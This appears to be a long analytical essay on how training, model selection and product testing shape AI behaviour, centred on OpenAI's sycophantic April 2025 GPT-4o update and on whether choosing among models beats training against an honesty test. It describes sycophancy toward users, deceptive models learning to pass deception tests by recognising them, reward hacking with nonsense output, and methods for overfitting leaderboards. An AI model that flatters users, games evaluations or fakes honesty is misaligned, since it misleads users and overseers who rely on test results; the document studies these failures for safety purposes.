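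HH broke a written rule. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told the assistant to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune pointed out during the rollback. OpenAI had therefore stated this part of the target clearly, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that OpenAI had substantially cut its safety staff in the year before the update. That might help explain the missing test, but the connection is circumstantial.

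OpenAI confirms the main decisions, while most of the detail about return rates comes from employees whom the Times does not name:

| Claim | Who supports it |
|---|---|
| The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | OpenAI |
| A/B tests were favourable, and the company launched despite testers' doubts | OpenAI |
| Users were more likely to return daily to HH | Four unnamed employees |
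| Model Behavior said that HH felt off | One unnamed member of the team; OpenAI confirms that some expert testers felt this |
| The team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy | Three unnamed employees |

The last claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both could be true if staff discussed the problem among themselves but left it out of their formal findings. Whether they reported it formally matters because it affects how much the people who approved the launch knew. Some retellings go further than the evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the team warned against the release, whereas the Times reports only that the team said HH felt off.

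### What training contributed

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including scores for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Times similarly reports that staff who examined the update after its launch found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

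A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a plain one on the main reward but three points higher on users' ratings. If the ratings have 10% of the total weight, flattery loses 0.9 points and gains 0.3, so training discourages it. At 20%, flattery still has a net loss of 0.2 points, but at 30% it has a net gain of 0.2, and training begins to encourage it.

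Three changes that each move 10% of the weight towards users' approval would therefore look harmless one at a time, but together they would reverse the direction of training. OpenAI often tests many small adjustments to training separately and then combines them into one model. Each change in the April update had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks the combination may have made the model sycophantic. It calls this an early assessment, and its post doesn't give the weights or any results for a version trained without the new reward.

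### What selection contributed

This process makes it hard to separate training from selection. The thumbs reward was a candidate change that had looked good in testing before OpenAI included it in the combined model. Testing therefore helped determine what HH learned, before any user compared HH with the other versions.

OpenAI then used A/B tests to judge HH on much the same evidence. It says that such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on that metric too. At Meta, an A/B test revealed that a chatbot with a high score from its reward model did not engage people. OpenAI's test could not catch its problem in the same way, because the test's metrics had the same flaw as the new reward.

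The effect of choosing among finished versions depends on how flattering the other versions were. Suppose there were five finalists and the A/B tests always favoured the most flattering. If one training recipe in ten produced a model at least as flattering as HH, a random choice would have given users such a model 10% of the time, and the A/B tests 41% of the time. Much of the blame would then fall on selection. If nine recipes in ten produced such a model, a random choice would have been almost as likely as the tests to give users one. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports how sycophantic the other finalists were.

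People made the final decision to launch. OpenAI says it had to choose whether to follow the good evaluation and A/B test results or the testers' subjective impressions. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and it now calls this "the wrong call". It could have held the update back despite the metrics, since the testers' "vibe check" existed to catch what the metrics missed.

### Removing one stage at a time

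Without the thumbs reward, the update would probably still have been sycophantic, but less so. The best evidence is GG, the late-March version that OpenAI restored after the rollback. GG came out before the new reward, and OpenAI described its behaviour as more balanced than HH's. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the Times counts GG among those updates.

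The new reward therefore cannot have been the only source of sycophancy. Users' preferences between pairs of answers may have been another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, researchers collected millions of these comparisons and trained updates to GPT-4o on them. It is unclear how much of this data went into GG, or whether GG itself was released because of a good A/B result.

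Without the A/B tests, OpenAI might have released a different finalist or delayed the update. It said it launched the update because users reacted positively, which suggests that those reactions were decisive. But its other evaluations also looked good, so it might have released the update anyway, despite the testers' unease. Another finalist might also have flattered users just as much.

Only the third case has a fairly certain answer. If the testers' doubts had outweighed the metrics, HH would not have reached all users on 25 April, and users would have stayed on GG, as they did after the rollback. OpenAI accepted GG's sycophancy because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back to an earlier one.

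A veto would therefore have prevented a bad launch without making ChatGPT safe. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some users had such conversations for weeks or months, but HH was the general default for less than a week, so these longer episodes must have involved other versions as well.

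### New rules for launches

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behaviour, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, improve its A/B tests, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. These changes most directly address the final decision to launch, because they give testers' objections a formal role. Outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI follows the rule, because they never see the versions it blocks.

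OpenAI said its training had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if people tire of flattery. But whether users come back daily is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and according to the employees, HH did well on it.

### Return rates after the rollback

OpenAI had tracked hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use since early 2023. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that this was controversial inside the company at first. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

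OpenAI defended its use of return rates that August in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It also tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Helpfulness does bring people back, but if the four employees are right, return rates also rose for a version that OpenAI withdrew as harmful.

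An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also shows that frequent use of ChatGPT is poor evidence that someone is doing well. It followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or distressed people may simply use it more, so the study doesn't show that heavy use caused harm.

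GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025 and validated users less. Some found it cold, and OpenAI soon gave paying customers access to GPT-4o again. Dupré (2026) reports in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths* that the company said customers had wanted more time to adapt and preferred the older model's warmth.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users. According to four employees, his message linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. The growth target gave staff a reason to favour model versions that users returned to more often, but it doesn't show that OpenAI chose versions on that basis.

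Altman went further in a December memo, telling staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. To Vima's *Ο Sam Altman σπεύδει να διορθώσει την κατεύθυνση της OpenAI* (2025), a Greek edition of the Journal's article, says these signals included users' one-click feedback. Training on them had brought a striking rise in daily users, and Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst side effects. OpenAI was returning to a source of data it had blamed for HH, though with safeguards it had lacked in April.

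*Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT*, published by OpenAI in January 2026, states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." This principle does not cover how often people return. A person who opens the app for two minutes every morning adds little to time spent but counts as a daily user. OpenAI planned to show advertisements below answers to people on its free and cheapest plans, so it would also earn more if they asked more questions. It was still using frequency of use as a public measure of the product's progress in June, when *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that people used ChatGPT more often over time.

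OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which Fortune (2026) put at about 100,000 people. That share is weak evidence of how attractive the model was, because users had to pay at least $20 a month and select it from a submenu for every new chat. *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, which Mint reprinted from the Journal, reports another reason for the retirement: officials said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

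Later models seem to flatter less. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, and Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* describes independent research on later models. One study found that GPT-5.2 performed substantially better on safety than GPT-4o, and another found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. A company can therefore reduce sycophancy while still tracking daily use, but these results don't show how much weight OpenAI now gives to return rates when choosing between versions.

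Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging, among other things, that it designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that encourage users to trust it (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge*, 2026). No court has established these claims. An OpenAI spokesman has pointed to protections such as parental controls and break reminders (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026).

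An earlier subpoena may produce better evidence about the April update. Attorneys general from 42 states served it on OpenAI on 12 June, seeking records on sycophancy and user retention, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If those records include the A/B results and training recipes of the other candidates OpenAI compared with HH, they could show whether OpenAI had a less flattering version to choose.

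## Is choosing among finished models safer than training on the same score?

Choosing among finished models is safer than training on the same score as long as developers produce the models without regard to that score. It loses this advantage as they use earlier scores to decide what to train next. Much of this selection happens before any user sees a model. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training and keep the one that does best on a test. They also compare training recipes by their test results, enter versions on public leaderboards, and may require a passing score before release.

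### Why training can ruin a good test

Suppose a company wants a model that doesn't deceive its users. One in ten of its training recipes produces an honest model, and the rest produce deceptive ones. Its test for deception is right 90% of the time for both kinds. If the company trained 100 models with recipes picked at random, it could expect these results:

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
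| Pass the test | 9 | 9 |
| Fail the test | 1 | 81 |

Half the models that pass are honest, so a company that trains one model after another and keeps the first that passes has a 50% chance of getting an honest one. Since 18 in 100 models pass, the company would have to train about 5.6 models on average.

The company could instead penalise the model during training for failing the test. Suppose a deceptive model that fails could pass after a small change to its weights, such as one that lets it recognise the test questions. Training will then tend to make that change rather than the larger one that would make the model honest. Every model ends up passing, but only 10% are honest, the same share as before.

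The 50% follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but the 10% is a plausible guess, because nobody can calculate exactly where gradient training will lead. The difference arises because discarding failures changes which model the company releases without teaching any model to pass.

The benefit depends heavily on how many of the models are honest and how well the tests distinguish them from deceptive ones. If only 1% of models are honest and they are only twice as likely to pass a test as deceptive ones, testing raises the chance of an honest model from 1% to about 2%. Seven such tests would raise it to 56% if their errors are independent. But if each test passes 80% of honest models and 40% of deceptive ones, the company would have to train about 270 models on average to find one that passes all seven.

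### Recipes that succeed or fail together

The calculation also assumes that one recipe's failure is no evidence that the next will fail. But real recipes come from the same researchers and use much of the same data. Honesty may also be easy enough to train that many recipes work, or so hard that none do.

Suppose a company thinks it equally likely that 20% of its recipes work and that none do. The average is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first try still has a 50% chance of being honest. But if no recipe works, the company will keep trying until a deceptive model passes by mistake, so its overall chance of ending up with an honest model is only 35%. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, that model has a 19% chance of being honest, because so many failures make it more likely that none of the recipes work.

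In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every recipe works and a 90% chance that none do. Trying recipes until a model passes then yields an honest model only 10% of the time, which is no better than training against the test. A company that reports a pass should therefore also report how many models failed before it.

### A pass mark or a contest

Developers often keep the highest-scoring model instead of the first one to pass. This helps if higher scores are better evidence of honesty, but it backfires if a few deceptive models outscore every honest one.

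Suppose 2 of the 100 models are like this. Keeping the first model that passes releases one of them 11% of the time, compared with 33% for keeping the best of 20 models and 87% for keeping the best of 100. Best-of-n sampling has the same weakness, but a company can generate thousands of drafts far more cheaply than it can train even 20 large models.

### Learning from failures

When an expensive model fails, most developers would look for the cause and change the training recipe. Whether this is better than starting again at random depends on what their changes do.

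Instead of discarding the failing models in the table, the company could repair each one until it passes. If every repair removes the deception, 91 of the 100 models end up honest. If every repair only hides it, 10 do, the same number as when the company trains against the test. Repairing gives a higher share of honest models than discarding once about half of the repairs remove the deception. The company can't learn from the test how many repairs do this, because models pass after either kind.

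Selection resembles training when a developer changes the recipe after each score. Both processes move towards higher scores, but the developer has much less information. Gradient training computes how to adjust every weight at each step, while the developer gets a few scores per model. Automatic methods such as Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to choose the next settings to try, make the developer's search more efficient and bring it closer to training.

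The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, makes a similar criticism of how Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models. Anthropic's report describes running the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and using the results to guide further training. nostalgebraist infers an unwritten rule that Anthropic repeats this until the model passes enough evaluations. Under that rule, the released model is certain to pass most of them, so passing is much weaker evidence that it is safe.

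A plan on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes such a loop. Developers would audit a model during training with several methods at once, including interpretability, which examines the model's internal workings. If they found signs of misalignment, they would try to identify the cause, rewind the training and try again with what they had learned. A superficial repair should be less likely to satisfy several methods than one. But each repetition is another chance of ending up with a misaligned model that passes the audits.

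Automated research can speed up this loop. Anthropic had Claude develop methods to reduce ten alignment failures by repeatedly testing candidates on benchmarks. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, and human researchers closed 20%. The humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their submissions after seeing the results, so the comparison mostly shows the value of repeated testing. Claude's best methods also worked on benchmarks withheld from the loop, which suggests many of the fixes were genuine. A withheld benchmark provides this evidence only while nobody uses its results to choose the next method.

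The number of repetitions also matters for claims about released models. Anthropic cites its pre-release audits as evidence that its current models are unlikely to sabotage the company's work, and it has also asked how reliable those audits are. Passing an audit would be stronger evidence if developers had never used that audit to adjust the model than if they had done so many times.

### When training on the test is better

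Keeping a test out of training preserves its value as a measurement, but training on it may produce more honest models in the first place. Bayes' rule puts both effects in one formula:

odds of honesty after a pass = (pass rate of honest models / pass rate of deceptive models) × odds of honesty before the test.

In the example, 10% of models are honest before the test, and honest models pass nine times as often as deceptive ones, so a model that passes is equally likely to be honest or deceptive. If training on the test makes every model pass, passing is no longer evidence of honesty. Training then matches selection only if it raises the share of honest models from 10% to 50%, and beats selection if it raises the share further. Training also needs only one run, while selection needs 5.6 on average.

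The case for training on an honesty test is most plausible early in training, when a weak model may be unable to fool the test and behaving honestly may be the easiest way to pass. If habits formed early persist, the finished model might stay honest even once it could fake honesty, but nobody has established that they do persist. Late in training, a capable model may find it easier to fake honesty than to become honest, which gives developers more reason to hold the test back from training.

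The argument against training also assumed that deceptive models that fail the test have similar weights to deceptive models that pass. But that similarity alone doesn't determine where training leads. If the rest of the training objective already scores one kind ten points higher than the other, a one-point penalty for failing the test will change little. The penalty does most harm when the rest of the objective scores both kinds equally.

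A company that can afford only one training run has no other models to choose from, so it gains more by improving the odds that this one is honest than by keeping its test out of training. Some tests are poor guides for both training and selection. If a test rewards a model for reporting few mistakes, a deceptive model that never admits any may pass more often than an honest one. In that case, selecting on the test lowers the chance of getting an honest model, as training on it would.

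### How much selection inflates a score

The dispute about honesty remains theoretical, but researchers have made a direct comparison for ordinary accuracy. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 small models on five tasks. In each run, they trained 30 versions with random settings, such as different learning rates. They picked one version by its score on separate validation data and one by its score on the test data, then compared the two picks on the test data. As a check, they also trained models directly on the test data.

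| Task | Average gain from selecting on the test data | Runs with no gain | Accuracy after training on the test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D (simplified digits) | 0.7 to 1.6 points | 41% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.1 to 0.2 points | 48% | 100% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 1.0 to 1.6 points | 13% | at least 98.9% |

On MNIST-1D, properly selected models scored between 54% and 65%. Selecting on the test data inflated these scores by less than two percentage points, while training on it inflated them by at least 35. The inflation from selection was small because the same version was often best on both sets of data. When Fregonara and colleagues tested the selected CIFAR-10 models on 2,000 new photographs, the two selection methods did about equally well.

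Rankings also hardly changed when the team selected every model on the test data. The team concludes that researchers should feel free to select models this way if they disclose it, and says the practice is already common. In the published procedure for RoBERTa, a well-known language model, researchers keep the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy and report its accuracy on the same data.

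The conclusion doesn't hold if only some competitors select on the test set. On MRPC, the DistilBERT model came last of eight under proper selection, but its test-selected score of 82.7% would have put it ahead of two properly selected rivals. The experiment used random search with only 30 versions per run. The team warn that methods that learn from earlier results could inflate scores more, and that the effect may build up when many groups reuse one test set for years.

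### Repeated use of one test set

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how bad that build-up could get, in theory, in machine learning competitions where entrants submit predicted labels and see their score on a hidden set of answers. If the submissions don't depend on earlier scores, the largest error in the scores grows very slowly with the number of submissions k, in proportion to √(log k). If entrants can learn from each score, the error can grow in proportion to √k.

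Their demonstration requires no knowledge of the task. An entrant submits many random sets of yes-or-no labels, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and then submits the majority vote of those sets for each label. Each set kept matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random submissions, the final entry should score about 57%, but it would still be right only half the time on new data.

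The Ladder limits this by showing a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeating the old one. With a margin of one percentage point, an entrant can see at most about 100 new scores, however many entries they submit. Blum and Hardt prove that the error then grows at most with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies this bound by about 1.3, while the possible error on an ordinary leaderboard grows tenfold. The protection is weaker if one entrant holds several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a test-data requirement that grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

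On a real competition with 1,785 submissions, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard, because there had been little overfitting to correct. Blum and Hardt suggest this is because entrants already follow something like the Ladder when they use the test only to see whether their latest version clearly beats their best one. A company that releases a model only after a clear improvement would get some of the same protection against overfitting.

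That protection may not extend to assistants, which developers judge by many scores at once. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, note that only a few versions can set a clear record on a single score, but when there are many scores, a version can be the best at some combination of them. They prove that the test set needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria until its size is proportional to √k, and that the number of criteria needed to reach that size grows only with log k.

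They demonstrated the danger on four benchmarks for language models. An attacker submitted thousands of "routers" that each sent every question to one of two existing models at random. The attacker then combined the promising routers by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack. A false winner is a final router that came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

| Benchmark | False winners when the attacker saw only new records in the total score | False winners when the attacker also saw results by task |
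|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM | 61% | 100% |

Even the more detailed feedback omitted any router that an earlier router had matched or beaten on every task. None of the final routers was the best on held-out questions. The attacker made 2,048 submissions for LiveBench and 32,768 for each of the other benchmarks, far more than the number of finished models any company submits. Allouah and Duchi do not settle how often ordinary development runs into the problem, and they cite a review of over a hundred competitions that found little severe overfitting. So far, the alarming results come from deliberate attacks, and the reassuring ones come mostly from ordinary use with a single score.

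### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings that account for each opponent's strength. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million such contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected a sample of contests from January to March 2025 to identify unreleased models. Some companies tested many versions privately and published only one. Meta had 27 private versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 over the whole period. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

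The team then ran its own test of private submission. It entered Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company free to publish either result would naturally publish the higher one.

In the team's simulation, picking the best of 20 private versions raised the expected rating by about 50 points, although a summary box in the paper gives about 100 points for only ten. The site's operators replied in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. By the operators' analysis, testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and this bias disappears as new votes arrive. They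 also argue that the two scores for the same model were within the expected error.

This last point is correct, but a company can exploit such errors. The identical copies' scores had margins of error of about 21 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, we would expect the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies to score about 21 points above its true rating. The same effect, known as the winner's curse, inflates the results of A/B tests. More votes reduce this effect, which helps explain why LMArena's figure is lower.

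New votes don't remove all of the advantage, because private versions usually differ, and one that voters prefer for its style will keep its lead. LMArena counts this as a benefit because the site helps companies find their best models. That is true only if voters' preferences match what other users need. When Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, users were puzzled that it didn't seem better than lower-ranked models. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the reason may be that the leaderboard version was "optimized for conversationality" and differed slightly from the one available to users.

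LMArena denies favouring large companies. It says that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its rules on testing unreleased models have been public since March 2024. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. This addresses lucky scores but doesn't reveal the losing versions' results. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and limit the number of private versions. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first response didn't address companies' freedom to publish only their best result.

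Private testing also gives a company training data, because the company receives the questions that visitors ask its models. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site, their win rates against a Llama model of similar size were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the copies trained with Arena data scored slightly lower than the one trained without it. LMArena objects that a language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the gain may not carry over to visitors' votes.

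## Why does the same target turn into different behaviour under each source?

Training, search and product testing can produce different assistants even when they start from the same target, "be helpful", and use the same proxy. They draw candidates from different places, score different things, and measure over different periods. They also differ in whether gains from one round carry over to the next.

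| | Reinforcement learning | Search | Product testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where candidates come from | The current model, which changes every round | One fixed model | Developers' proposals for the next version |
| What receives the score | An answer, and through it the weights that produced it | An answer | A whole version of the product |
| What the score can reflect | The text of an answer or conversation | The text of an answer | Whatever users do over days or weeks |
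| Whether gains accumulate | Yes, in the weights | No, unless drafts build on earlier drafts | Yes, from release to release |

### Help and flattery under each process

Suppose a proxy equals real help plus flattery. All numbers in this example are assumed. Across one model's answers to a question, help and flattery vary independently, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

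The best of 16 drafts scores on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The proxy's standard deviation is √2, so the gain is 2.5 points. Help and flattery contribute about 1.25 points each. Each trait's share of the gain matches its share of the score's variance, as in the regressional effect.

A product test compares the averages of whole versions, so variation among a version's own answers cancels out. Five versions built from the same base model might differ little in average help (standard deviation 0.2) but more in average flattery (0.6), because one line in a system prompt can make every answer more flattering. Flattery would then account for 90% of the variance (0.36 of 0.40). Even if the test measured the proxy perfectly, picking the winner would raise help by only 0.07 and flattery by 0.66.

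If training can shift the two averages freely, raising both by m takes m² nats, so 10 nats raises each by about 3.2. With the 1.84 nats that best-of-16 uses, training would raise each by 1.36, slightly more than search does. In this case, training and search differ mainly in how far they raise the averages.

Real help has a limit, because an answer can't do more than solve the user's problem. If average help cannot exceed 2, training reaches the limit at 4 nats. Further pressure increases only flattery, which rises to √(2K − 4) after K nats in total. Search would need about 260 drafts per question to reach that limit. Product testing would need about 27 rounds, if the versions in each round vary around the last winner as before, and flattery would have risen by 18 by then.

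To compare the results for users, assume also that a unit of flattery does half as much harm as a unit of help does good:

| Process | Help | Flattery | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 drafts | 1.25 | 1.25 | +0.62 |
| Best of five versions | 0.07 | 0.66 | −0.26 |
| Training, 4 nats | 2 | 2 | +1 |
| Training, 10 nats | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Training, 20 nats | 2 | 6 | −1 |

Training does harm here only when it goes too far, so stopping earlier would help. The product test applies little pressure but does harm from the first round, because the versions differ mostly in how much they flatter. Its developers would need versions that differ more in how helpful they are, or a metric that doesn't reward flattery. The companies that run such tests have not published how much real versions differ in tone and helpfulness.

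### Scoring answers and scoring whole models

Giving two training methods the same reward is one way to study how behaviour depends on what is scored. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, scores several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies instead make copies of the model, add small random changes to each copy's weights, score each copy as a whole, and move the original towards the copies that did well. In this respect, evolution strategies resemble fast, automated product iteration.

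Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used both GRPO and evolution strategies to make a 7-billion-parameter model more concise. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Under GRPO with little or no KL penalty, the model sometimes learned to produce a few nonsensical symbols of the right length. This never happened with evolution strategies, even without a KL penalty. The best setting for evolution strategies earned about the same reward as the best setting for GRPO, with half the KL divergence.

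Qiu and colleagues suggest two reasons. GRPO explores by varying each word, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns a high reward. Evolution strategies look for a region of weights where copies of the model with slightly different weights do well on average, and a trick that works for one copy often fails for the others. Both explanations are plausible, but the team had no direct evidence for the mechanism, and the comparison covers only one simple reward.

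The two methods also draw on different candidates. In the Countdown puzzle, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The smallest model tested initially solved 0.1% of the puzzles. Reinforcement learning raised this to at most 0.5%, because the model produced almost no correct answers to reinforce. Evolution strategies raised it to 14.4%, because changing the weights could produce models that gave answers the original practically never gave. A developer who proposes a new version can get past the old model's limits in the same way, but best-of-n cannot.

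Altered copies of a model that are good at a particular task may be easier to find when the model is large. Gan and Isola (2026) report that randomly changing a large model's weights quickly produces such copies. For small models, these copies are so rare that finding them takes gradient descent or another step-by-step method.

Scoring whole models also has a drawback, because all the random changes in a successful copy receive credit, including those that didn't contribute. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks in turn. Evolution strategies and GRPO reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies changed the weights about 90 times as much. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by 0.62 nats with evolution strategies and by 0.01 nats with GRPO.

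Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk through the many directions in weight space that hardly affect the score. In a random walk, the distance travelled grows with the square root of the number of steps. The measured distances after 100, 200, 300 and 400 updates were 87, 123, 150 and 173, which fit this pattern almost exactly.

The effects on behaviour were mixed. On a general-knowledge test, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. On an instruction-following test, evolution strategies gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. Relative to the change on the trained task, evolution strategies caused on average 2.3 times as much drift on other tasks as GRPO, but there were only three runs and the results varied widely. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) also reports that models trained with evolution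 strategies gradually lost an earlier skill, though it tracked only one.

Scoring whole models seems to make some tricks harder to learn but let more unrelated changes through. Unrelated changes should get through more often in product testing, where a company may compare five versions rather than thousands of copies and so has little chance to separate the changes that helped from those that came with them.

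### What weeks of use can reward

A reward model reads one answer or conversation and gives the same text the same score every time. A live test can also capture how people change with use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to chat with one of five versions of a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The versions ranged from cold and formal to very warm and personal, which the researchers controlled by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity at different strengths.

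In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warm versions noticeably more helpful, but they felt more distress at parting from them, and this difference grew over the month. At the end, they also wanted future AI companionship 5.8 points more than users of the cold versions did. A separate group that had only one conversation showed no such effect a month later.

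A reward model trained on first-session ratings would have overestimated how much people would like the warm versions in the long run. A month-long test would have shown that they came to like them less. But if the company judged that test by retention, it might have rewarded attachment rather than liking. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cold one, about one more came to want the assistant more while liking it less. The month of warm conversations had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health.

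Kirk and colleagues did not measure retention, because the participants had agreed to chat every weekday. It is therefore still unknown whether this kind of attachment brings people back when nobody asks them to return.

The warmest version was less appealing than a moderately warm one. A company that increased warmth gradually and tested each change would probably stop near the middle. A reward model that had learned "warmer is better" from moderate examples would keep rewarding more warmth, which is the extremal effect again. Live testing is safer in this respect because the company keeps taking new measurements as the product changes.

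Live tests can also reward features outside the conversation. A daily reminder brings people back whether or not the assistant is useful, so once the company adds one, return visits become worse evidence of usefulness. A single release can be enough to cause this. *Clarifying Thoughts on Optimizing and Goodhart Effects* points out that causal failures like this don't need much optimisation pressure.

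### Averages hide individuals

Scoring each answer separately can teach a model to treat users differently, as it did in the Williams study. Averaging over users encourages this much less. When a model is trained on users' ratings, each susceptible user can reward a manipulative answer directly. But if manipulation doubled the return rate of the most susceptible 2% of users, from 20% to 40%, the overall return rate in an A/B test would rise by only 0.4 points. The company would need about 160,000 users in each group to detect that reliably.

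An average can also hide harm to some users. *What's the Harm?* (Kallus, 2022) gives a simple case in which one coin flip decides whether a user would stay with the old version, and a separate, independent flip decides whether they would stay with the new one. Half the users stay under each version, so the average effect is zero. But a quarter of all users would have stayed with the old version and leave because of the new one.

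A test can only set bounds on this share, because nobody can observe the same user at the same time under both versions. If retention is 20% under the old version and 22% under the new one, the new version could be driving away anywhere from zero to 20% of users. At 20%, the company loses every user it would have kept under the old version and keeps different ones instead. Kallus shows how to narrow the bounds using what the company knows about its users.

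*False Discovery Rate Controlled Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection for Online Controlled Experiments* (Xie, Chen and Shi, 2018) describes a tool that Snap used to find groups of users who respond differently to a change. A company that gave each group its own version would be using product testing to treat users differently, much as training can. So the contrast between product testing and training depends on the common practice of choosing one version for everyone.

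### When help and flattery are connected

In the example, help and flattery are independent. If the more flattering versions also tend to be less helpful, a product test can reduce help. With the assumed spreads, this happens when the correlation is below −1/3. At −0.5, the winning version is 0.04 less helpful than average and 0.66 more flattering.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general rule for how any trait changes, whether or not the reward model was meant to measure it. For training, they assume the same ideal reweighting by exp(λ · score) that Aouad and colleagues used. Under light pressure, the average level of the trait changes by about

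λ · Cov(trait, score),

where the covariance is taken across the base model's answers to the question. For best-of-n, the exact change is

n · Cov(trait, uⁿ⁻¹),

where u is an answer's score percentile. In both cases, the trait grows if it is common among high-scoring answers. If the base model never agrees with a particular false claim, the covariance is zero and neither process can increase agreement with it.

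The team tested this on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When another model answered the same prompts with best-of-n, agreement rose with n on those prompts and fell on the rest. One reward model can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic on some questions and less on others, and an overall average would partly hide both changes.

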